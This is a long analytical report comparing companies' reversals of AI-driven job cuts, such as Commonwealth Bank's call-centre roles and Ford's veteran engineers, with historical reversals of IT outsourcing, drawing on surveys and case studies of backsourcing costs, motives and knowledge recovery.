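In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it no longer needed 45 people who answered customers' calls. Their jobs were among 90 cut at the time, according to the Cootamundra Herald. The bank had introduced a voice bot to triage incoming calls and said the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, disputed this. Its members reported that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. According to the union's *WIN*, the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21, after a review of about three weeks, the bank conceded. It apologized to the staff and told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment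 "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant.

Bordoloi attributes the reversal to a bot that struggled to cope, while the bank admitted that it had poorly estimated how many people it needed. A bot can handle every call it was designed for and still leave staff with more work if total calls rise. If it takes 2,000 calls a week and customers make 3,000 more, the staff have 1,000 extra calls to answer. The bank could therefore have judged the bot correctly and still misjudged how many staff it needed, though the union called the bank's claim about call volumes an outright lie.

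Hardly anyone needed rehiring. The bank let the affected workers stay in their current roles, move to other jobs in the bank or leave with their redundancy terms. The reversal went smoothly because the bank cancelled the cut while the people who knew the work were still there, so it doesn't show whether a company could rehire such people a year or two later.

The reversal didn't change the bank's general direction either. The Star's *Top Australian banker flags job cuts as more AI tools roll out* (2026) reported that chief executive Matt Comyn said in May 2026 that "some work will be done by smaller teams." The bank cut about 300 jobs early in the year, announced 176 technology and engineering cuts in July, and planned at least 172 more in September. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported that the year's total had passed 1,000 by the union's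 count. The bank says more than 500 people whose roles it cut have moved to other jobs at the bank. Many of these cuts were in technology teams, so they don't show that the bank later removed the 45 phone jobs.

### Ford

In the usual account, Ford replaced its veteran engineers with AI, saw quality collapse and begged them to return. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford let go of the engineers who checked quality and rehired 350 of them in June 2026. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) also reports 350 rehires.

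Ford's own account differs on the dates and the people. The company said it had hired the 350 over the previous three years, so the hiring began around 2023, before executives described it to reporters in June 2026. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, the group included former employees and people from Ford's suppliers. Bussewitz describes them as "hired or promoted," so some may never have left Ford. None of these statements mentions a layoff made because of AI.

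Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, admitted that the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* quotes Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, on the mistaken belief that AI would produce a high-quality product if Ford simply gave it the design requirements. Those requirements evidently left out much of what experienced engineers knew about how parts fail. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* adds that Ford had not preserved this knowledge before many of those engineers left. They could have left for many reasons, including retirement or a better offer from a supplier.

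The veterans now run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford has kept those tools, including a system of more than 1,000 cameras, built from ordinary smartphones, that checks hose and electrical connections at 33 plants.

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey, which measures quality in the first three months of ownership. But it remained the most recalled carmaker in America and expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because a car can be recalled years after an engineer designed the faulty part. The survey result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the veterans rather than the cameras or other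 changes at Ford.

The Ford case supports Brown's argument in one respect, though it isn't clearly a reversal of an AI job cut. Ford needed tacit knowledge that its software lacked, and it got some of that knowledge from people who had been working for suppliers, as Brown says companies did after outsourcing. Ford could do this because other firms in the industry still employed such engineers.

### IBM

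IBM's human resources agent, AskHR, answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person, according to Illingworth. IBM describes the remaining 6% as complex cases that need human judgment.

In February 2026, IBM's chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do." Many writers connected the announcement to IBM's earlier replacement of HR staff with AI. Information Age had already listed IBM in 2025 among companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI, in IBM's case much of the HR division. Bordoloi writes that IBM rebuilt its entry-level hiring after the HR overhaul left critical tasks unattended.

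This connection is weak. LaMoreaux was announcing a program for beginners across IBM's US business, not for the experienced HR staff whose work AskHR took over. The hard 6% of HR questions also wouldn't explain why a company as large as IBM would triple its junior intake. IBM may well have decided that it had hired too few young people, but that would be a change in its hiring plans. It wouldn't mean that AskHR failed or that anyone got an old job back.

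By late 2026, IBM was still a standard example of the AI boomerang, even though it had kept its AI agent. Its hiring plan is more relevant to Brown's premise that nobody is now learning the work, because at least one large employer said it intended to train more beginners in jobs that AI can supposedly do.

### What the companies misjudged

Illingworth argues that none of these companies found that the technology couldn't do the work. He thinks they counted what the automation produced but overlooked how their employees had been handling problems, for example by catching mistakes before they reached customers. His explanation fits Commonwealth Bank fairly well but fits Ford badly, since Galhotra said the automated systems had not delivered the desired results.

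Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, gave Bussewitz a related explanation. Employees do a good deal of work that appears in no job description, such as noticing a colleague's mood or calling an impromptu meeting, and companies tend to overlook it when they hand the listed tasks to AI. Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University added that firms often haven't documented even routine procedures such as bookkeeping. If so, a manager could test the AI on every task in the job description and still be surprised by what no longer gets done after the employee leaves.

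Some cuts may have had little to do with AI's abilities. In *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, Angelo (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing. When such a company hires again, its decision is poor evidence about what AI can do, because the company never handed the work over to AI.

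### How the jobs come back

The roles companies refill often differ from the ones they cut. The Washington Times reported in March that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles to help steer their generative AI services. A former support agent might return to review a chatbot's answers, for example. That job requires different skills and may need fewer people.

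Some jobs return at a more junior level. Lacey Kaelani, who runs the job search engine Metaintro, told the newspaper that companies were posting junior positions similar to ones they had cut six to twelve months earlier. This is good for beginners, who get a place to learn, but may disappoint experienced workers hoping to return at their old salaries.

Workers asked to return tend to want more money, and Gartner expects rehiring to cost more, but Forrester expects companies to reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages. Both could happen at the same company. If a claims adjuster asks for a 20% raise to return, the insurer may agree because it needs that person's knowledge of its systems, or it may hire someone cheaper in another country. Stan points out that in the second case the worker suffers for the employer's mistake.

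If a company replaces its staff with AI and then pays an outside supplier to do the work, it has reversed the AI job cut by outsourcing, which complicates the comparison between the two. People do the work again, but the company still lacks the skill in-house and might later face the difficulties of backsourcing. Staffing its own office abroad would avoid that.

Commonwealth Bank shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell these outcomes apart. According to Information Age, it emerged in 2025 that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia. In July 2026, the union accused it of "fake redundancies" and of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. The dispute concerned technology jobs, and the bank did not present these cuts as failed AI experiments. Still, when an employer automates and offshores at the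 same time, people can mistake either change for the other. If a survey asked such an employer whether it had refilled the roles, the answer might depend on whether the manager counted the jobs abroad.

### Did cutting staff bring higher returns?

A survey that Gartner (2026) published in May found no sign that AI-attributed job cuts improved returns. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at organizations that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or had deployed AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among those with higher returns on the technology as among those with modest or negative results. If the cuts had generally improved returns, a few reversals would matter less, because employers could treat them as occasional failures of a sound policy.

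Suppose that 140 of the 350 organizations had high returns, 210 did not, and 80% of each group cut staff. Then 112 of the 280 organizations that cut staff would have high returns, as would 28 of the 70 that didn't. Both shares are 40%, so knowing that an organization had cut jobs would not help anyone guess whether its technology had high returns.

The finding is useful but narrow. Gartner's release gives no results by the size of the cuts, so a company that cut 1% of its staff may count the same as one that cut 20%. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, told Angelo that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts." Small cuts could hardly have affected returns much either way. If only about 70 organizations had made no cuts, chance could also hide a difference of ten percentage points between them and the rest.

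The survey also covered a single point in time, so it can't show cause and effect. Companies with disappointing technology may have cut staff to recover the expense, while successful ones cut at the same rate because they needed fewer people. Angelo's account also suggests that many organizations cut staff whether or not AI was producing results, in which case the 80% includes a lot of ordinary cost-cutting.

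Poitevin concludes that layoffs "may create budget room, but they do not create return," and that companies do better by investing in people who can guide the technology. The survey supports the first claim better than the second, for which Gartner's release gives no figures. Gartner also sells advice to executives deciding how to make such investments. Still, the result gives employers reason to doubt that job cuts are in themselves a sign of successful automation. It does not show that the cuts did harm, and it describes the technology of 2025.

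### Would better AI make rehiring unnecessary?

The age of the evidence seriously limits how well these reversals can predict the next ones. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were judging systems they had installed by mid-2025, Ford's disappointment goes back further, and Careerminds asked about layoffs made between early 2025 and early 2026. AI systems have improved enormously since then. An outsourcing supplier usually improves gradually, as it hires more staff and they gain experience, whereas an AI vendor can improve its service for all its customers within weeks by releasing a new model. A company that regretted cutting jobs for AI in 2025 might therefore be content with the same decision now.

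If so, the outsourcing precedent fails, because Brown's argument starts from the assumption that companies will keep needing people for the work. Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, thinks even the earlier systems were good enough. He told The Washington Times that AI was "more than up to the task" but that the companies weren't, because they had skipped the hard part. Vaughan's business is built around AI, so he has an interest in that view, but Commonwealth Bank's admission about its own assessment fits it.

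Better AI would remove some causes of the reversals more easily than others. Klarna's is probably the easiest to remove, since a more capable assistant should give better answers, although some customers may still want a person. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that an angry customer wants a human to listen, and doubted that AI could yet replace this in a way that felt meaningful. At Commonwealth Bank, a better voice bot might have taken more calls, but managers would still have needed an accurate forecast of the remaining calls. The effect at Ford is harder to predict. A stronger model could find flaws that the old one missed, but it can't draw on unrecorded failures that engineers remember.

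Large job cuts continued in the second half of 2026, and at least some employers are doing well financially. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that Australia's four biggest banks have cut or plan to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. ANZ shed 3,500 staff in the year to September, and its net profit rose 23% to 7.27 billion Australian dollars. In October, National Australia Bank announced cuts that Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) puts at 2,500 people. The bank has since postponed 1,500 layoffs from before Christmas to late January.

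It is too early to call these cuts a success for AI. Profit can rise because of interest rates or a smaller wage bill long before poor service drives customers away. Most of the cuts are also so recent that any problems may not have shown yet. It also isn't clear that AI is doing the work. The union attributes many of the jobs lost at Australian banks over the past two years to offshoring or AI, without separating the two. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee questioning the banks, accused them of getting the work done offshore. If Husic is right, some of these cuts have lasted because people in other countries took over the work.

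Figures on service are more direct evidence. Commonwealth Bank says its self-service messaging resolved about 84.6% of the enquiries customers made there from start to finish in May 2026, according to IT Brief Australia. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that by July the bank was planning to extend the AI agent that connects customers to support beyond its retail bank, so it had evidently not given up on AI after the voice bot affair. But the 84.6% is the bank's own measure and covers only messaging, so it excludes customers who phoned because they didn't expect a machine to help.

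A high resolution rate doesn't mean that a company can cut the same share of jobs. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 requests a day, of which 940 are simple and take a person five minutes each, while 60 are complex and take 40 minutes each. The simple requests require 4,700 minutes of work and the complex ones 2,400. An AI system that handles all the simple requests resolves 94% of the total, the same share as AskHR, but removes only about 66% of the work. A manager who cut 94% of the staff would soon have to rehire because about 34% of the work would remain.

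The same arithmetic shows why further improvement could matter so much. If a system's resolution rate rises from 84.6% to 94%, the share of requests left for people falls from 15.4% to 6%, a drop of about 61%. Total requests would have to grow to more than two and a half times their old level before staff had as many cases as before. A company that refilled roles while its AI was at the lower rate might find a year later that it had hired too many people.

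However, none of these measures shows an AI agent doing a whole job. Klarna's figure of 853 agents is the total work from many conversations, and Commonwealth Bank's rate covers enquiries. A human support agent may also notice that dozens of customers have the same problem and warn the product team, which a resolution rate would not measure. The objection needs evidence from an employer that gave such a job entirely to AI, measured errors and complaints for at least a year, and did not add staff elsewhere. The Australian banks could provide this evidence by 2027 if they published those figures.

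### Would companies still need people to oversee the AI?

The best reply to the objection is that a company may need people for reasons other than skill. Commonwealth Bank has an AI agent that watches for new kinds of fraud around the clock and proposes rules to block them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it takes effect, according to its newsroom (CommBank, 2026). Even if the agent's rules were better than any analyst's, a customer whose legitimate payment failed would want an explanation, and somebody at the bank would have to answer for the rule that stopped it.

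The bank has also limited what its AI may do for customers. An assistant it presented in May can reorder statements and troubleshoot a shop's payment terminal, but it doesn't give advice on regulated financial products or make decisions for customers (CommBank, 2026). These limits leave some work to people even if the model could do it. Company directors also have a personal reason to be cautious. Husic has questioned whether their insurance would cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences.

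Oversight can't preserve every job, though. At Commonwealth Bank, a team of analysts approves fraud rules for a system that processes more than 20 million payments a day, and checking each payment by hand would take far more people. According to The Washington Times, several experts predict that successful companies will keep smaller teams to work with AI on customer-facing services instead of eliminating whole departments. A company that cuts a department of 100 and then needs ten overseers has to refill only ten roles, leaving the other 90 people out of work.

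The limits aren't permanent either. Regulators may relax them, or companies may decide that a person who approves everything the AI proposes only adds delay. Executives already disagree about how much AI will decide. In a separate Gartner survey that Angelo describes, about a third expected autonomous AI to help people make decisions but not make them itself, while 27% expected it to decide with little or no human involvement.

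The ten overseers would still be hard to replace. A fraud analyst has to recognize a bad rule to reject it, and an engineer who reprograms Ford's inspection tools needs the same kind of judgment. Better AI may therefore leave companies needing fewer people than before the cuts, but a larger share of those people will have to be experienced.

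## How often was outsourcing reversed, and for what reasons?

Companies that outsourced work often took some of it back, but few took back most of it, and outsourcing kept growing. The reversals had more varied causes than Brown's article suggests. Some followed poor service or rising costs, but others followed a merger or the arrival of a new chief executive. Many dissatisfied clients never took the work back.

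### Canadian Pacific

Brown's own example, the railway Canadian Pacific, outsourced its IT in stages. In December 2003, it hired IBM to manage its computing infrastructure under a seven-year contract worth about $200 million. About 100 of the railway's employees moved to IBM under the deal, according to the Canadian legal publication Lexpert. IBM and the Indian company Infosys later took over work on the railway's applications, according to Progressive Railroading's *CPR contracts IBM, Infosys to manage application development* (2007). In February 2009, the railway renewed the infrastructure contract for five years, according to a joint announcement by Canadian Pacific and IBM (2009).

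*Recovering from Outsourcing*, a 2011 post by Brown, summarizes a video interview with Heather Campbell, then the railway's chief information officer (CIO). The renewed contract still had more than two years to run. HP and the Enterprise CIO Forum, which had published the video, sponsored the post. In Brown's summary, outsourcing had destroyed the IT group's morale and much of the knowledge it had built up. Campbell chose to keep the remaining staff. She got to know them and then helped them rebuild their skills, especially in project management, so that projects would finish on time.

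The post is about retraining staff and mentions nobody the railway hired back from a supplier. It therefore doesn't illustrate the recovery that Brown's 2026 argument depends on, in which a company gets its knowledge back from the supplier's people. It also isn't an example of backsourcing, because IBM was still running the infrastructure.

The railway reversed its outsourcing a year later, under different management. In 2012, activist investors bought a large stake and installed a new chief executive, Hunter Harrison. He asked a new CIO, Michael Redeker, to bring as much IT as possible in-house. In IT World Canada's *5 lessons from new technology leaders*, Redeker recalled that seven large vendors had been running the whole operation. Within two years, the railway had built its own data centers and taken over its networks and application support. The IBM renewal would have expired at about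 that time, so leaving may have cost little.

The railway also replaced its old mainframe. According to VCE's *Vblock Is Cornerstone of New In-House IT Operation for Canadian Pacific* (2013), a case study by the company that sold the railway its new equipment, the system went from purchase in July 2012 to full production in November. A company that replaces its systems as it brings work back in-house may not need everything the supplier's staff knew about the old ones. Brown's argument doesn't account for this possibility, which could make some losses of knowledge less harmful than they seem.

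### Four other reversals

JPMorgan Chase is probably the best-known outsourcing reversal. In December 2002, the bank signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM, which would take on about 4,000 of the bank's employees and contractors. The bank cancelled the contract 21 months later, according to Channel Insider's *Why JP Morgan Chase Really Dropped IBM* (2005), and planned to take the staff back.

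In the meantime, JPMorgan had merged with Bank One, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, became president of the combined bank. The technology magazine Baseline reports that management then reviewed the IBM deal. McDougall (2004), in *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form*, reports that Dimon had already scrapped a $2 billion contract with IBM and AT&T at Bank One in 2002. Dissatisfaction with IBM is hard to tell apart from Dimon's preference for in-house technology, especially after so short a trial.

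The figures for what JPMorgan paid to reverse the deal deserve some suspicion. *East, West, Would Home Really Be Best?*, a study of offshore outsourcing from the research archive of Aston University in Britain, quotes an earlier paper that put the cost between $14 million and $107 million. Wong (2008), in *Understanding IT Backsourcing Decision*, gives a general estimate by Gartner that backsourcing costs 2% to 15% of a contract's annual cost. JPMorgan's contract averaged about $714 million a year, so the estimate gives:

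2% × $714 million ≈ $14 million

15% × $714 million ≈ $107 million

The match suggests that someone applied Gartner's percentages to the contract, which would make the range an estimate, not a record of what the bank spent. According to insideARM's *J.P. Morgan Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal*, the bank expected no material financial impact.

The supermarket chain Sainsbury's outsourced its IT to the consulting firm Accenture in 2000, under a seven-year contract worth £1.7 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *Sainsbury’s saves on IT after ditching Accenture*. Tech Monitor reports that about 800 staff moved to Accenture. The companies later extended the contract to 2010, but in October 2005 they announced that the work would return to Sainsbury's.

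The Sainsbury's announcement *J Sainsbury plc and Accenture announce change in IT resourcing* (2005) credited Accenture with more stable systems and lower operating costs, and attributed the decision to bring IT back in-house to a change in the supermarket's priorities. This account may have been partly diplomatic. The two companies planned to keep working together, and Progressive Grocer's *Sainsbury's Dumps Inefficient Systems* describes a £260 million write-off for flawed IT and supply chain systems and a return to manual stock control.

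About 470 people had moved to Sainsbury's when the transfer finished six months later. Sainsbury's (2006) put the cost of leaving at about £65 million and expected to recover it in less than two years. The contract averaged about £243 million a year, so the exit cost was about 27% of one year's fees, well above Gartner's 15%. In another example, from Wong, the insurer Farmers Group paid $4 million in cancellation fees and penalties to leave a ten-year, $150 million contract, also about 27% of an average year's cost. Gartner's range may be too low for companies that leave early, but two cases aren't enough to establish that.

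Santander's British bank brought its call centers back from India in 2011 because customers preferred British ones. It had outsourced the calls in 2003, when it was still called Abbey, and closed centers in Bradford, Derby and Warrington, which affected about 400 jobs, according to Information Age's *Santander to move call centres from India to UK*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the bank hired 500 additional staff to bring the calls back. They worked in Glasgow, Leicester and Liverpool, so although Santander refilled roles, it probably rehired hardly any of the people who had lost their jobs in the other three cities. MPA's *Santander brings call centres back to UK* adds that the bank invested significantly in hiring, training, IT and redesigned premises, but gives no total.

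Continental Airlines reversed its outsourcing only in part. When Janet Wejman became its CIO in 1995, the airline had about a dozen IT staff, having outsourced nearly all its IT to Electronic Data Systems (EDS) four years earlier. IT World Canada's *IT comes back home* describes how Wejman expanded the staff to 400 and split the work about evenly with EDS. The airline took back software for reservations and customer service but left the data center with EDS, which Wejman thought could run it better and more cheaply. A survey that asked only whether companies had reversed their outsourcing would count Continental as a yes, even though EDS kept about half the work.

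### How many clients took work back?

According to two widely repeated figures, about 70% of clients reported bad experiences with outsourcing and 25% brought work back in-house. Both figures come from *Calling a Change in the Outsourcing Market*, a report that the consulting firm Deloitte published in April 2005. Deloitte's press release, which appears in Finextra's *Outsourcing falling from favour with largest firms*, gives the percentages but not the number of participants. *Outsourcing Deals Recycle a Sad History* (Moore, 2005) puts that number at 25 companies, so the 25% represents about six of them.

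Those companies were unusually large, with average annual revenue of $50 billion, according to the trade publication SourcingMag. Moore also cites a much higher figure from the same report, that 64% of respondents, or 16 companies, had brought some services back. The press release's figure includes only those that did so after realizing they could do the work better or more cheaply themselves. The other ten may have had different reasons or taken back only something small.

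Later surveys are larger but measure different things. Greengard describes a Deloitte survey, published in 2012, of respondents in 23 countries. Of these, 48% had ended an outsourcing contract early, and 34% of that group had taken the work in-house. For its *Global Outsourcing Survey 2024* (2024), Deloitte asked more than 500 executives how much work they had taken back. The Aston study surveyed 196 senior executives at American and British firms on whether they had taken back any work from offshore suppliers. Wong collected several older estimates.

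| Source | Group | What counted as a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald and Willcocks (1994), in Wong | Organizations that cancelled a contract early | Taking the work in-house | 22% |
| Lacity and Willcocks (2000), in Wong | Organizations with IT outsourcing contracts that ended | Taking the work in-house | 34% |
| Gartner, in Wong | Discontinued contracts | Taking the work in-house | 42% at mid-sized businesses, 56% at small ones |
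| Deloitte 2005, in Moore | 25 very large companies | Taking back some services | 64% |
| Deloitte 2012, in Greengard | All respondents | Ending a contract early and taking the work in-house | About 16% |
| *East, West, Would Home Really Be Best?* | 196 firms with offshore suppliers | Taking back any offshored activity within three years | 42% |
| Deloitte 2024 | More than 500 executives | Taking back some work within five years | 70% |
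| Deloitte 2024 | More than 500 executives | Taking back more than half of the work | About 9% |

Much of the variation comes from whether a figure covers all clients or only those that ended a contract. A company that has just ended a contract has to put the work somewhere, so a fairly high share of such companies take it in-house. The share of all clients is lower because, at any given time, most have not ended a contract. Multiplying Deloitte's two percentages for 2012 gives 48% × 34% ≈ 16% of all respondents. Moore cites a Dun & Bradstreet survey in which half of outsourcing deals failed within five years. If a third of those clients had taken the work in-house, that would be about 17%, though some failed deals may have continued.

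The rate depends just as much on what counts as a reversal. In the 2024 survey, 70% of respondents had taken work back. Of those, 65% had taken back less than a quarter of their outsourced work (about 46% of all respondents) and only 13% had taken back more than half (about 9%). An insurer that takes back one of its 20 outsourced services counts among the 70%, even though its supplier still provides the other 19.

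Many more clients considered taking work back than did so. According to SourcingMag's *Research*, the consulting firm Compass found that only 4% of 70 North American organizations with outsourced IT would rule out taking it back. Unhappy clients could also renegotiate or switch suppliers. In Deloitte's *2016 Global Outsourcing Survey*, 61% had switched suppliers to fix problems instead of bringing the work in-house.

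Outsourcing itself kept growing. In 2005, Deloitte had predicted that it would lose its appeal for large organizations, according to IT World Canada's summary, *Calling a change in the outsourcing mart*. By 2012, a Deloitte director was describing the return of work in-house as a "small but growing trend" and outsourcing as still dominant. In 2014, Deloitte reported that outsourcing was growing in every function it surveyed, and in 2024, 40% of respondents expected to invest more in it while 20% planned to invest less. These surveys show no general retreat from outsourcing, though they draw on different respondents each time and don't measure the industry's revenue. Deloitte also advises companies on both outsourcing and backsourcing, so it can earn money from either.

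Clients reversed many outsourcing contracts, at least in part, but businesses as a whole kept outsourcing. This supports Brown's argument in one respect, because a growing industry kept employing people who could do the work. But the companies Brown treats as the precedent were a minority. Disappointed clients more often kept paying an outside company, and the closest equivalent for AI would be to buy a better system.

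### Why companies took it back

Veltri, Saunders and Kavan (2008), in *Information Systems Backsourcing*, divide the reasons for bringing IT work back in-house into problems and opportunities. The problems were rising costs, poor service, loss of control and supplier know-how that did not match the client's needs. The opportunities came from changes inside or outside the client company, such as new executives, a merger or sale, or a decision to treat IT as more important to the business. A company could therefore take work back even from a supplier that performed adequately.

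*Information Systems Backsourcing* (von Bary and Westner, 2018) reviews 31 publications on bringing outsourced IT work back in-house. Some of the evidence came from press coverage of 33 cases, according to the review. Unmet expectations were discussed as a motive in 19 of the publications, changes inside the client company in 13, and changes outside it in 12. These counts show what researchers have written about, but not how often each motive drove a decision.

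Wong's list of 13 reversals, also drawn from the press, better shows how the motives combine. New management and a change in the role of IT each appear in six cases, cost in five, and poor service and loss of control in four each. Ten of the 13 involved at least one change at the client, such as new management or a merger, and eight of those ten also involved a problem with outsourcing. The other two were the health insurer PacifiCare, which cited only an acquisition, and the hospital group UMass Memorial, which cited only a change in the role of IT.

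This list doesn't match Brown's account of the research, in which nearly every company complained of lost expertise, lost control and higher costs. Eight of the 13 companies cited at least one of these, but none cited all three, even if "lost expertise" includes a supplier's poor know-how. Brown may have had other studies in mind, and press reports include only what companies were willing to say. Three companies, including JPMorgan, complained of poor supplier know-how, which Wong defines as a supplier's failure to maintain expertise or lack of competence. This casts some doubt on the premise that suppliers kept the knowledge safe.

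Wong also interviewed ten senior IT managers at four organizations in 2004 and 2005. New management contributed to the reversal at three of the organizations, and at one of these, a consumer goods company, it was the only factor. At a government agency, the new CIO had outsourced similar work in a previous job but judged this project too strategically important to leave with a supplier. A manager at a service company recalled that executives had outsourced because they were tired of dealing with IT. The company's new IT director did not believe in outsourcing everything, but the company still planned some offshore outsourcing even as it brought the rest back in-house.

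In 2012, General Motors announced that it would bring most of its IT back in-house over three to five years under a new CIO, Randy Mott, according to TechHive (2012). Ralph Szygenda, a former CIO, had championed outsourcing. New executives may find it easier to reverse a decision they didn't make, though a board that already wants a reversal may also hire a new executive to carry it out.

Employers have reversed AI layoffs for the same mix of reasons. In Robert Half's Canadian survey, 38% of employers that had reinstated roles cited increased business demand, and 38% cited AI's need for more human oversight, according to Human Resources Director. The survey also found that 37% said their teams had not adopted the AI tools fully or consistently, which is as much a management problem as a technical one. No survey of AI reversals seems to have covered whether the executive who cut the jobs was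 still in charge when the company refilled them, although the outsourcing cases suggest that this would be worth asking.

Outsourcing clients generally took longer to reverse their decisions than companies that cut jobs for AI. In Wong's list, the median reversal came after about three years, and the range was from one year at Lehman Brothers to eight at Farmers Group. Most of the employers in the Careerminds survey had refilled roles within six months, although that survey could hardly have picked up slow reversals. An AI reversal in 2026 is therefore early by outsourcing standards, and some companies that seem content with their cuts may still reverse them.

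### Why unhappy clients stayed

The Aston study examined why relatively few disappointed firms bring work home. It tested a model in which dissatisfaction makes a firm look for an alternative, but managers choose backsourcing only if they think it is safe and can get colleagues to agree. Executives rated statements on a seven-point scale. Three measured their dissatisfaction with offshore suppliers, and three measured their inclination to backsource, such as "We are seriously considering bringing back offshored activities."

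Dissatisfaction raised the inclination to backsource, with an estimated effect of 0.57, but four other factors changed how strong that effect was:

Effect of dissatisfaction = 0.57 − 0.19L − 0.14Q + 0.14P − 0.18S

L is the financial loss managers expect from ending the contracts, Q is the drop in quality they expect from bringing work back in-house, P is political support within the firm for bringing it back, and S is spare money. Each factor is measured in standard deviations from the average firm, and about one firm in six would score more than one standard deviation above average. The table shows the effect when one factor is low or high and the others are average.

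| Factor | Effect of dissatisfaction when the factor is low | Effect when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Expected financial loss | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Expected drop in quality | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Political support for backsourcing | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Spare money | 0.75 | 0.39 |

A high expected loss thus halves the effect of dissatisfaction. If all four factors are unfavorable by one standard deviation, the effect falls to −0.08, which is close to zero, so a firm could be very unhappy with its supplier and still want to leave no more than a satisfied firm does.

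The result for spare money surprised the researchers, who had expected rich firms to be more willing to pay for a reversal. They suggest that spare money makes managers complacent or lets them spend on other remedies, such as closer supervision of the supplier. Firms with money to spare might also prefer to look for a new supplier. Expected technical difficulty made firms less inclined to backsource in general, but did not reliably change the effect of dissatisfaction.

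These estimates are rather fragile. The researchers invited nearly 50,000 firms but got only 196 usable responses, and they measured each of the four factors with a single statement. The result for financial loss also depends on the model's adjustments. In the raw data, executives who expected a larger loss were slightly more inclined to bring work home. The result for spare money holds in the raw data too, where having more of it went with a weaker inclination. The most important limitation is that the study measured executives' inclinations and didn't track whether they later brought work home.

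If the same factors operate after AI job cuts, their effects will partly offset each other. Expected financial loss should deter companies less than it did after outsourcing, because a company that cancels an AI service after six months faces nothing like Sainsbury's £65 million bill. Dissatisfied companies should therefore reverse their cuts more readily. But a company may have spent heavily on severance and on rebuilding its processes around AI, and its managers may not want to write that off.

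Expectations about quality could encourage or discourage rehiring. Managers whose chatbot annoys customers will probably expect people to do better, as Klarna's did. But if the AI handles most cases well, or the company's remaining staff have forgotten how to do the work, managers may fear that bringing people back would make the service worse. The Aston study cites a report that service at JPMorgan suffered for up to a year because staff returning from IBM avoided committing to projects. As AI improves, more managers may decide that keeping an imperfect system is safer than bringing in a new team.

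Internal politics probably favors keeping the cuts while the executives who made them remain, because reversing them would mean admitting a mistake and the workers who would gain have already left. The study found that executives with longer tenure were less inclined to backsource, which fits the many reversals that followed new management. Companies would therefore probably refill roles more often after a change of leadership, or use new job titles so that nobody has to call it a reversal. Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts without a change of leadership, but it was under outside pressure from a union and a workplace tribunal.

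The result on spare money suggests that the richest companies will be slow to rehire even when AI disappoints them. They can buy a newer model, hire consultants or pay a few specialists to supervise the system, whereas a company with less to spend may have to choose between the AI and the people. Rehiring could therefore be a misleading measure of regret, since some of the unhappiest employers would never do it. Companies that expect the change back to be technically difficult should also be reluctant to rehire, whether or not they are unhappy with the AI, particularly if they have rebuilt their software so that only an AI system can easily use it.

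Firms that had already taken work back in the previous three years were less inclined to do so again. The researchers suspect that the difficulty of the first attempt discouraged them, but these firms may have had less work left that they wanted to take back.

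## How did companies recover the knowledge they had outsourced?

In most published cases, companies that took work back recovered enough knowledge to run it. Some of that knowledge came from the supplier's staff, but some companies relearned the work from written procedures, and others hired experienced people who had never worked for the supplier. Brown is therefore partly right that suppliers kept outsourced skills on their payrolls, where clients could buy them back. The claim fits specialist work much better than simple work.

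### How clients came to know less than their suppliers

When a company outsources, its experts move to the supplier or to other jobs in the company. The people who stay behind mostly manage the contract and gradually lose touch with the work, so the supplier comes to know more about it than the client does. Ejodame and Oshri point out in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing* that the two sides also differ in how well they learn from each other. Large suppliers regularly take over clients' work and have practiced methods for it, while a client may take work back only once.

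NAV, Norway's labor and welfare agency, had a particularly wide gap in technical knowledge. Its software suppliers described proposed changes in technical detail. A manager said the agency's staff, who weren't developers, could not understand these descriptions and had to take them on trust. NAV's employees were not allowed to change any code. *Bringing it home* (Lassenius, Mohagheghi and Seide Molléri, 2025) reports that technical knowledge built up at the suppliers and passed from one to the next when contracts changed hands.

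A client trying to close such a gap needs a supplier that can explain what it knows. Ejodame (2017), in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in information systems backsourcing*, surveyed 120 British client firms and concluded that success also depended on the supplier's ability to pass on its knowledge. Brown's argument also depends on this, because a supplier's skills are of little use to a client if the supplier can't or won't teach them.

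### Taking the work back, step by step

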